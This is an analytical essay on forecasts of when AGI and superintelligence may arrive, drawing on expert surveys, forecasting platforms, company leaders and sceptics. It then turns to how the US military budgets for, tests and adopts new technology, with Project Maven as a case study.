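AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. It carried out the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, says the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

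The researchers estimated the year by which there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. Over those eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

When AI Impacts asked about every *occupation* instead of every task, the median answer was 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the latest survey. Taken literally, the task and occupation answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that can do all the tasks in an occupation can do the job. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the occupation question requires economic deployment as well as capability. But in the definitions for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both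 tasks and occupations. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people picture a neat piece of work when they read "task", and a whole career, with its difficult clients and odd exceptions, when they read "occupation".

Smaller changes to the question can also move the median by ten to fifteen years, as Sarma and colleagues note. For example, some respondents name the year by which the chance reaches 50%, while others give the chance by a certain year. Each person also supplies only three points, so the analyst has to fit a curve through them and then combine everybody's curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that both steps need judgement, so a date such as 2042 depends partly on the analyst's choices.

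Forecasters give more modest answers to questions that are actually about deployment. LEAP's experts expected generative AI to assist with only 18% of American working hours in 2030, though many people in the AI industry expect AGI by then.

Few polls ask about superintelligence by name, but the news site Cybernews did in a survey of 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, which Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes in Romanian. About 22% thought that AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. For superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best human experts across a wide range of fields, 6% thought that it existed, 21% expected it in six to ten years and 13% thought it might take more than 25. About half said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have said this and also that AGI exists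 or will arrive within five years. This is the newest of these polls and has the earliest dates, but its sample is too small to rely on heavily.

### Forecasting platforms and specialists

Expected dates for AGI have shifted much more on Metaculus, a website where volunteers are scored on the accuracy of their forecasts, than in the surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that such forecasts once put AGI about 50 years away but by early 2026 put it around 2030, even under definitions that require skill in robotics. Sarma and colleagues also place the central estimates of prediction markets and computing-based models in the 2030s.

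People who specialise in AI forecasting are even more confident. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* assesses the results of a forecasting survey run by the website AI Digest. Half the participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Their median predictions for the 2025 benchmarks closest to AI research were mostly accurate. But Epoch describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals of a kind common in the AI safety community. People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason than others to choose that career, so the group's confidence partly reflects who joins it.

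Well-known forecasters also tend to revise their dates in the same direction at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* shows that only one of the forecasters it tracks, the writer Benjamin Todd, moved to an earlier date during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. They were all reacting to the same new models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

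### Company heads, their staff and Geoffrey Hinton

The heads of AI companies usually give the earliest dates, and they have the most to gain from them. Investors who believe that superintelligence is near will pay for the data centres it needs. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that superintelligence was "in sight", while his company, Meta, was spending billions of dollars on a superintelligence division. In early 2026, some heads of AI laboratories put AGI one to four years away.

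Several of their earlier deadlines have passed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted one as correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. The website picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss.

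Amodei's employees at Anthropic are almost as bullish. In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its staff, and the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults similar questions. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. The public's figure rose to 44% in a September poll. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that the median employee also expected AI to be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030. If that happened, the feedback loop in the AI Futures Model would be well under way.

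The two groups agreed much more closely about the present. About a quarter of each thought that existing AI could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* argues that if better access to AI explained the gap, the staff would also rate today's systems more highly. That is a fair point, though people who have watched several generations of models being developed might know more about the rate of improvement than about any one model. They also work for a company whose value depends on what people think AI will be able to do, and the survey can't separate the effect of their knowledge from that of company culture.

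Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, has less of a commercial motive. He resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. In September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade above 10%. That estimate came from the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, and Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* discusses it. The estimate is about extinction, but AI would presumably have to be extremely capable to kill everyone, so anyone who accepts it should also put the chance of such AI arriving by 2036 above 10%.

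Hinton's best-known dated prediction failed. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outdo them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction.

### How the forecasts have done so far

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that most groups had underestimated it, although missed deadlines like these give the opposite impression. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts did so somewhat less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18.

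Todd's own forecasts were too low as well. As a member of the LEAP panel, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panellists predicted a lower score, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

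The largest forecasting error concerned the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In the December 2024 survey of researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem of that kind was about 2054. In 2025, LEAP's experts gave probabilities of success by 2040 that ranged from 30% among the more cautious to 81% among the more confident (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, about 28 years before the researchers' median date, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

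These misses are a reason to suspect that 2042 and 2050 are too late, because both groups who gave those dates have since seen AI do things they thought were many years off. But moving every date 28 years earlier would be a mistake. Mathematics, like programming, suits AI unusually well because results are easy to check, whereas the LEAP milestone includes every desk job. Forecasters also did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and Todd finds none.

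### The sceptical case

The best-known sceptics are the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but gradually and under human control. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the view they oppose into three claims: that AI will soon automate its own development, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives.

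Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest against the last of these. They separate invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from the legal review site Jotwell, training a language model is invention, using it to build a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting law firms to rely on the tool is diffusion. Diffusion is slow because organisations, regulations and habits have to change. Narayanan has not softened this view in response to newer models. In 2026 he told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that the effects would take "decades, not months or years".

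Radiology and the lack of any large effect on growth both fit this premise. dkalish replies in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that profit and the race between the United States and China will remove many of the obstacles. In the AI 2027 scenario, both governments create special economic zones with fewer rules. The reply has some force, but the economic data don't yet show this happening. A more serious limitation of the premise is that slow diffusion delays the effects of superintelligence but not necessarily its arrival, since a company could build one while most law firms were still using older software.

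So the date of arrival depends more on whether AI can take over AI research. Sceptics have new evidence on this. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay, based on two case studies, which concludes that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, and a June essay which argues that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't. Two case studies can show that agents still fail at something, but they are little evidence of how long the failure will last, and the record of the past 18 months gives no reason to expect it to last for decades. The claim about engineers is bolder, and companies did still employ them in late 2026. Anthropic's staff overwhelmingly expected the company to hire more people over the following year, even though most of them also thought that AI would be able to do at least 80% of their work by 2030.

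Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust benchmarks, because a lawyer's job includes much that a law exam doesn't test. This argument has failed in mathematics. Todd had also expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, but AI crossed it within a year or so. The argument has held up better outside mathematics, where benchmark scores have risen rapidly without a comparable rise in economic output so far.

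Another premise is that "superintelligence" is a confused idea, because people owe their power mostly to tools and institutions, and an AI with more raw intelligence would not automatically gain power over them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that the world's unpredictability limits how well some tasks can be done, and it predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had drawn level with superforecasters. People took third and fourth place in the contest, so it is still open to argument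 whether AI meaningfully outperforms them, but while there may be a limit to forecasting accuracy, human experts had not already reached it.

Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, also complains about confusion, arguing that fusion engineers know what they are trying to build, whereas nobody knows how to measure a superintelligence. This is a fair criticism of the definitions, including the numerical one from the AI Futures Project. However, Donovan's description of language models as "bad at math" was out of date within a year. Donovan also questions the motives of people who promise superintelligence. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular because people would like it to be true. Both suspicions may be correct, but neither helps predict when superintelligence will arrive.

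The sceptics' thesis is hard to test against new models. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had come round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood it. The thesis never depended on models ceasing to improve, so the mathematics results of 2026 don't refute it. A sudden change in the wider economy, or AI research that carried on at full speed without people, would count strongly against it.

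AI systems that anyone can use now rival the best human forecasters, but their successes are on ordinary questions that resolve within months, so they do not settle the matter. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges. Questions about superintelligence also have no resolved forecasts to show who is good at answering them, a problem Sarma and colleagues observe across the whole field.

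## How the US military budgets for, tests and approves new technology

The US military will have to acquire superintelligence through the same process as any other technology, unless somebody grants an exception. An official must state a need for it and put it in a budget, and Congress must agree to fund it. The technology then needs a contract, security approval, testing and training. Different people control each step. The process is slow partly because, as Steckler observes, each cost overrun or failed programme encouraged new rules.

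### The requirement and the money

A requirement is a formal statement of what the military needs, for example a drone that can fly for ten hours without satellite navigation. Requirements are meant to stop a service from buying equipment that nobody needs or that doesn't work with the other services' equipment. From 2003 to 2025, a council of the services' second-highest officers had to approve major requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025), approving a single document once took 800 days, though the article was written in praise of the end of JCIDS and the figure may come from an unusually slow case. Each service now approves its own requirements.

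The US military budgets for new technology through a yearly process called Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced the original version in 1961 to tie spending to strategy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the Pentagon's policy chief leads the planning phase, which sets priorities. Each service then writes a five-year spending plan, which a central office of cost analysts reviews. The comptroller oversees turning the plan's first year into a budget request, which usually goes to the White House in December and to Congress in February. The cycle typically begins more than two years before the year the money is spent. Seraphin writes in *Streamlining Defense Procurement to Bridge the Valley of Death* that getting money this way is essentially a two-year effort for most new ideas.

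Congress makes the final decision, and it sometimes disagrees with the services. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on one better able to operate under enemy jamming. The appropriations committees have repeatedly blocked it because they don't like the replacement plans. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Steckler that a meeting about the centre's funding felt like being "punched in the face for 30 minutes". The committee wanted a line-by-line account, and Shanahan wanted room to experiment. Both positions are reasonable, since Congress needs detail to know what it is paying for, but researchers can't list every experiment in advance.

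If Congress hasn't passed a budget by the start of the financial year on 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps spending at the previous year's level. The Pentagon isn't allowed to start new programmes under a continuing resolution, as Breaking Defense explains, so a late budget holds back new technology more than existing technology.

### The contract and the security approval

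Once the money is available, a contracting officer can sign a contract. Competition rules are meant to get a fair price and prevent favouritism. Plumb and Horowitz (2025) say in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that drafting a contract takes weeks, and they think AI could do it in hours. Choosing between bidders can take much longer. On a large programme, a senior official also has to approve the buying strategy at each major decision point.

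Software then needs an authority to operate, the formal permission to run on a government network. One badly secured program can give an attacker a way into everything connected to it, so the official who grants permission must accept that risk on the government's behalf. The process has no standard length, because it depends on how secret the network is and how much of what the software is built on already has approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that the defence act for the 2026 financial year requires mandatory timelines for the officials who approve cloud-hosted software, apparently because Congress thought the wait too open-ended.

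The same act also requires the Pentagon to finish a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and use it on all its major AI systems by January 2028, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Companies will release many new frontier models before then. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a very powerful model used by a small team could fall outside the rule. Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and from three before use, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for an urgent military need.

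### Testing

Federal law requires the military to test weapons under realistic combat conditions, with typical soldiers or sailors operating them. A central testing office oversees these tests, because people who have spent years working on a weapon are poor judges of whether it works. Testing accounts for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons, according to a RAND report that Steckler cites.

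The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that finds targets for the Navy, shows that a quick contract does not always lead to quick deployment. The Navy received an urgent request in 2011, awarded Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012 and had the aircraft flying in 2013. The Pentagon did not clear it for operations until 2019, six years after the first flight. Testing did not take up all of that time, because engineers were still developing the aircraft. Accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, which makes it hard to argue that the tests were too strict. In 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of the Fire Scout.

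The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense system (THAAD), which shoots down ballistic missiles, took even longer. The Army signed the contract in 1992 and testing began in 1995, but the first system didn't enter service until 2008, 13 years after testing started. Lockheed, the manufacturer, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused years of failed tests, so more careful early work might have brought THAAD into service sooner. THAAD also failed tests after software upgrades as late as 2020. That is a worrying precedent for AI, because a company may replace its model several times a year, and testing one version gives only limited evidence of how the next will perform.

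### Training and doctrine

The services must still write doctrine, their official guidance on how to fight with the technology, and train people to use it. Army operators of larger drones train for at least a year before they fly real missions. The Army's new course for small drones takes three weeks, and the Marine Corps has courses lasting two to 15 days.

Software takes less training to use than a drone does, but people have to trust it. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, a warship captain postponed an AI-based software update that was ready for use, because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler, who heard about the case from a defence official, blames the lack of doctrine and training. The captain may also have been right, since changing a ship's software while it is under missile attack is risky.

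### A software tool proposed in January 2027

Suppose that in January 2027 an officer proposes software that predicts which helicopter parts are about to fail. The Pentagon has just sent its 2028 budget to the White House, so the officer will have to wait for the 2029 budget, which covers the fiscal year starting in October 2028.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The officer proposes the tool | 0 |
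| Mid-2027 | The service puts it in its five-year plan | about 6 |
| December 2027 | The Pentagon sends its request to the White House | 11 |
| February 2028 | The president sends the budget to Congress | 13 |
| October 2028 | The financial year begins under a continuing resolution | 21 |
| March 2029 | Congress passes a full budget | 26 |
| July 2029 | The service signs a contract | 30 |
| January 2030 | Security approval and testing finish | 36 |
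| April 2030 | The first units complete their training | 39 |

The dates up to October 2028 follow the normal budget calendar. The later dates are illustrative and assume five months under a continuing resolution, four for the contract, six for security and testing together, and three for training. The tool then takes 39 months, 26 of which are spent getting the money. If the idea had come in time for the 2028 budget, the tool would have arrived a year sooner.

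A service can legally avoid most of this delay if it already has a funded programme broad enough to cover the tool. It then doesn't have to wait for a new budget, and the same assumptions give 13 months. For inexpensive software, it therefore helps an officer most to know someone who controls a suitable budget line.

By April 2030, the AI model the officer had in mind would be more than three years old. The service could substitute a newer one if the contract allowed it. Hegseth's AI strategy sets a target of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release, with a Barrier Removal Board to waive rules that get in the way.

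### The twelve-year average

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, publishes the standard figures on delivery times. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the costliest weapon programmes now take just over 12 years on average to get from programme start to initial operational capability, when some units can use and maintain a basic version. That average rose during the year.

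The figure is largely a forecast. Among the 75 major programmes, the 43 that had reached this point took 132 months on average, or 11 years. Another 17 had not reached it and expected to take 149 months, which is where the "over 12 years" seems to come from. The average for all 60 is

(43 × 132 + 17 × 149) / 60 ≈ 137 months

or about 11.4 years. The remaining 15 had no date to report or kept it secret. But GAO expects the 12-year figure to get worse, because six programmes have yet to set new dates and eight others postponed important tests or reviews without officially moving their delivery dates.

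Some programmes fail after years of work. In late 2025 the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling a new control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion. The Army cancelled the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, after more than seven years.

These are mostly ships, aircraft, missiles and satellites, so 12 years is a poor estimate for a chatbot, though a better one for a robotic fighter jet. Plumb and Horowitz describe a much faster software project, which helps command centres process data from across the armed forces. The project went from being widely criticised to producing a minimum usable version in 18 months, and the software was in use around the world six months later. Plumb used to run the office that led the project, so the account is favourable to it, but even allowing generously for that, the project took far less than 12 years.

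### Faster routes

Congress and the Pentagon have created several ways to shorten the process. One is the other transaction agreement, a contract exempt from most federal procurement rules. The Pentagon uses these agreements mainly for prototypes, partly to attract technology companies that don't want to change their accounting to suit the government. A successful prototype can lead to a production contract without another competition. This speeds up contracting, but the service still needs security approval, trained users and money for production. In the example above, an other transaction agreement could save only part of the four months allowed for contracting.

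That helps to explain why the Pentagon can run many AI pilot projects but adopt little of the technology. In August 2025, Plumb and Horowitz complained that the Pentagon was stuck in "experimentation mode" in its new contracts with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, even where the tools had proven results.

Under the software acquisition pathway, a short statement of needs and an agreement with the users replace the long fixed requirement, and developers release a working version early and keep improving it. In March 2025 Hegseth made this the preferred route for all software in weapon programmes. In its 2026 review, GAO found only three programmes using it, up from none the year before. Another 48 used modern software methods on routes designed for other purposes. Two of the three had switched only after their five-year rapid-prototyping efforts ran out. GAO reviewed the most expensive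 weapon programmes, so its count misses a lot of ordinary software.

Those rapid-prototyping efforts belong to the middle tier of acquisition, which gives a programme five years to build a prototype or field a system. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route started with immature technology, and many ended without anything the military could field. The F-15EX fighter started with proven technology and reached full-rate production within five years. The route therefore works best for technology that is nearly ready. A commercial AI model may still count as immature even though it is already on sale, because GAO normally counts a technology as mature only after someone has demonstrated it in a realistic environment. Success in an office is weak evidence of how a model would perform on a jammed network with an enemy feeding it false data.

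Commanders can also submit an urgent-need request, which skips much of the usual process for approving requirements and funding. The Fire Scout began with such a request and still took eight years. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, troops made urgent requests for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. Steckler attributes the deaths of hundreds of soldiers and marines to delays of several years in meeting these requests.

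A newer scheme, set up in 2022 to buy innovative technology faster, has done better with a cheap attack drone called LUCAS. SpektreWorks, a company that may have as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. SpektreWorks was able to move faster partly because it had copied the design of Iran's Shahed drone, which had already proved effective in other countries' wars.

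### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler attributes slow adoption only partly to delays in buying and testing. Using autonomous drones as the main example, Steckler divides the obstacles into eight groups.

| Barrier | Example | In a major war | What Steckler recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-recognition models run about 30% worse on small devices than in the lab | More money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain | Fund research |
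| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as helpers for its helicopter pilots | Slows the early stages, then gives way | Reward experiments and honest feedback |
| Bureaucratic processes | Each failed programme brought new rules | Mostly gives way | Streamline, but keep minimum standards |
| Political obstacles | Members of Congress protect old ships to save jobs | Among the first to fall | Sustain funding and political will |
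| Industrial challenges | Chinese drones make up 90% of the US commercial market | Output rises, but shortages of parts and minerals persist | Invest at home and work with allies |
| Testing and evaluation | Fire Scout and THAAD | Speeds up, with a minimum level of safety | Keep and modernise |
| Integration | Drones, aircraft and artillery must share the same airspace | Stays difficult | Put AI specialists in fighting units |
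| Oversight | Permission to fire took five minutes in Iraq and up to an hour in Afghanistan | Partly speeds up | Keep human authority and accountability |

Testing and oversight are the barriers Steckler most wants to preserve. He wants to keep the tests because haste has killed soldiers before. Marines in Vietnam received M-16 rifles that were highly prone to failure. In the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more of the planes to engine trouble than to enemy fire. He wants to keep oversight because he expects that if commanders hand too many decisions to machines, the threshold for using force will fall and crises will escalate faster.

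The United States has adapted quickly in some wars and slowly in others. Within weeks of Pearl Harbor, it set up a board that could redirect whole industries, but it had spent the previous two years preparing while other countries fought. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the Army and Marine Corps took several years to begin serious work on new counterinsurgency doctrine.

The framework lists what goes wrong but doesn't measure how long each barrier lasts. Its categories also overlap, as Steckler acknowledges. A late budget, for example, is both political and bureaucratic. Drones are also a particularly hard case because somebody has to manufacture them. For software, the only industrial barrier is computing power, for which the Pentagon has requested $4.2 billion. Getting the money took two-thirds of the time in the calendar above, and Steckler thinks a war would shorten that part most easily. If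 he is right, war should speed up the adoption of AI software more than the adoption of drones.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration is trying to get some of that speed in peacetime. On 20 August 2025, Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of JCIDS within 120 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The council that used to approve requirements now ranks the most important problems facing the joint force. A new board, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, is supposed to match funding to those problems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Ends JCIDS in Major Requirements Reform*. The replacement process took effect on 15 January 2026.

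The old system was slow, but companies knew what to build. Steckler worries that without minimum standards, neither companies nor buyers will know what should be built. A service official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025) had a similar doubt, asking, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?"

The Pentagon has also replaced its programme executive offices with portfolio acquisition executives, each of whom controls a family of related equipment. One person can now move faster than several offices that each handle part of a problem. But the new offices also take on specialised work, such as airworthiness and cybersecurity, that separate teams used to do. Central control doesn't guarantee speed, either. A single office has run the F-35 fighter for three services since 2001, yet the programme has had more than a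 decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

Congress wrote much of this approach into the defence act for 2026. GAO reports that the act requires the secretary to supply the forces with what they need "expeditiously", to involve the people who will use the equipment, and to base the system on experiments and repeated improvement. The act also supports managing equipment by portfolio and buying commercial products. Another provision requires a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI, including AGI, and report by 31 January 2027. The committee has no staff or budget of its own. By the end of June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it existed, though the law doesn't require an announcement.

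In a May 2025 memorandum, the Pentagon cut the staff of the office that oversees testing by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. Steckler quotes two former testing directors who warned of "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". Steckler argues that the number of human evaluators limits the testing of autonomous systems as much as the technology does. If so, the staff cuts will probably mean either longer waits for testing or less thorough tests. The 2026 act restricts the secretary's power to eliminate certain teams that test cybersecurity by attacking the military's own systems, but this protects only part of the testing work.

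The people who buy the technology are leaving as well. In GAO's review, 40 of 48 programmes reported problems with staff losses, hiring or retention. One lost 38% of its core staff in a year and replaced a third of those who left, which made it about a quarter smaller. Another said a new recruit from outside government takes between eight months and a year to become useful, including the wait for a security clearance. Recruiting AI specialists is harder still. A private-sector recruiter told RAND that their company pays software engineers more than the law allows the government to pay its most senior civil servants, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can’t Attract & Keep It*.

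### The record of earlier reforms

The history of acquisition reform gives little reason to expect new reforms to succeed. A 2011 Army report subtitled "An Elusive Goal" reviewed half a century of attempts and found that one study after another had reached the same conclusions and produced "only minor improvements". GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) finds that since 1990 the costliest programmes have wasted billions of dollars and often failed to deliver anything usable. The Pentagon has agreed with many of GAO's recommendations but has not fully carried them out.

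Supporters of the current reform can reply that the White House, the Pentagon and both parties in Congress all want it, and that they have already abolished JCIDS instead of adding to it. Competition with China and the war in Ukraine have also made delay harder to defend. LUCAS shows that the Pentagon can now buy a simple weapon quickly, but one small contract for a copied design is limited evidence about more complicated weapons.

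GAO's delivery times can't settle the argument yet, because most of the programmes in the average began long before 2025. Even in later years they may be a poor test of ending JCIDS, because GAO counts from the start of a programme and much of the work on requirements comes earlier. Ending JCIDS could therefore save two years without shortening the 12-year average.

The reform will probably help most with inexpensive software and simple equipment, where paperwork takes up much of the time. It is less likely to help with complex weapons, which spend years in development and testing, and the loss of so many testers could delay these weapons or make them less reliable. The main changes also don't shorten the budget calendar. Congress set up the Commission on PPBE Reform (2024) to study that calendar, and after two years it recommended replacing the whole budget process. It also recommended letting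 the Pentagon start new programmes under a continuing resolution, which would have given soldiers the helicopter tool in the example above five months earlier.

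## Project Maven, from pilot to wartime use

Project Maven began in April 2017 as a small Pentagon project to find objects in drone video with AI. By February 2026 it had produced the Maven Smart System, which American officers used to choose targets in the first hours of the war with Iran. The software spread because commanders wanted it, so its spread gives some idea of how fast the US military can adopt AI when demand is strong.

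### From drone video to command software

The Pentagon started Maven because its aircraft recorded far more video than people could watch. One speaker quoted by Breaking Defense (2024) remembered seven-person teams that worked every day of the week, got through 15% of the video and threw the rest away. Satellites made the problem worse. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar said one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 analysts.

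Maven began as a small trial for Air Force special operations (Defense One, 2025). Its engineers used computer vision, a kind of AI that learns to recognise objects from labelled pictures. People labelled the training images, which numbered at least four million according to Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*. Analysts in the Middle East were using the first algorithms by December 2017.

Google, an early partner, withdrew after many of its employees protested in 2018 against its work on military AI. Palantir, a data company that already worked for the government, soon replaced it and has been the main contractor ever since. Because the replacement was so quick, the protest probably delayed the project less than the headlines suggested, although nobody has published an estimate of the delay.

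In 2022 the Biden administration divided the project. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial pictures, took over the computer vision in January 2023. The Pentagon's AI office paid for licences to the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software in which officers see the results. The split is why sources give two dates for when Maven became a programme of record. NGA's part became one in 2023, according to a Palantir press release quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to give the Smart System the same status by the end of September. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have announced whether they met the deadline.

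### What the computer vision and the language model do

Before the Smart System, an officer planning a strike might have had to consult eight or nine separate systems and carry printouts between them. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. The Smart System puts the data on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.

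A strike begins when a computer vision model examines a drone or satellite feed and draws a yellow box around something that looks like, say, a missile launcher. An analyst checks the label and, with a few clicks, turns the detection into a proposed target. The software then ranks the aircraft and weapons that could reach it by flight time, distance and fuel. An officer picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

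Language models came later and work mostly with text. NGA was planning experiments with them in 2023, and in November 2024 Palantir announced it would bring Anthropic's Claude onto classified networks. Users can ask Claude questions in ordinary English about documents they upload. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at NGA, said such models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and propose courses of action. They can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections, such as trucks that visit the same warehouse every Tuesday. Another tool helps officials decide which intelligence they may share with allies.

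Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has explained how much of the targeting against Iran depended on Claude. War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Steckler says that Maven relies mainly on computer vision and that frontier models are a recent addition. The two accounts are compatible if computer vision and older intelligence supplied most of the candidate targets and Claude helped to sort them.

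### How long each stage took

The table measures time from April 2017. A combatant command is a headquarters that runs American military operations in one region or of one type, such as transport.

| Stage of uptake | Event | Date | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Analysts in the Middle East use the first algorithms | December 2017 | 0.7 |
| Funded programme | NGA's computer vision becomes a programme of record | 2023 | about 6 |
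| Access | A Palantir contract covers five combatant commands | May 2024 | 7.1 |
| Regular use | Central Command uses the Smart System for its opening strikes on Iran | February 2026 | 8.8 |
| Access | Every combatant command has the Smart System | by March 2026 | 8.9 |
| Funded programme | Deadline for making the Smart System a programme of record | September 2026 | 9.4 |
| Access | Marine units at every level can get accounts | October 2026 | 9.5 |
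| Reorganised way of fighting | Not yet reached, in Steckler's judgement | | |

The date for regular use is the latest defensible one. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) points out that American forces had used Maven's tools to identify targets in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine before the war with Iran. Central Command also had a working Maven Smart System in 2024. A fair estimate of the time from pilot to regular use is therefore about seven years for the most eager headquarters and about nine for the combatant commands as a group.

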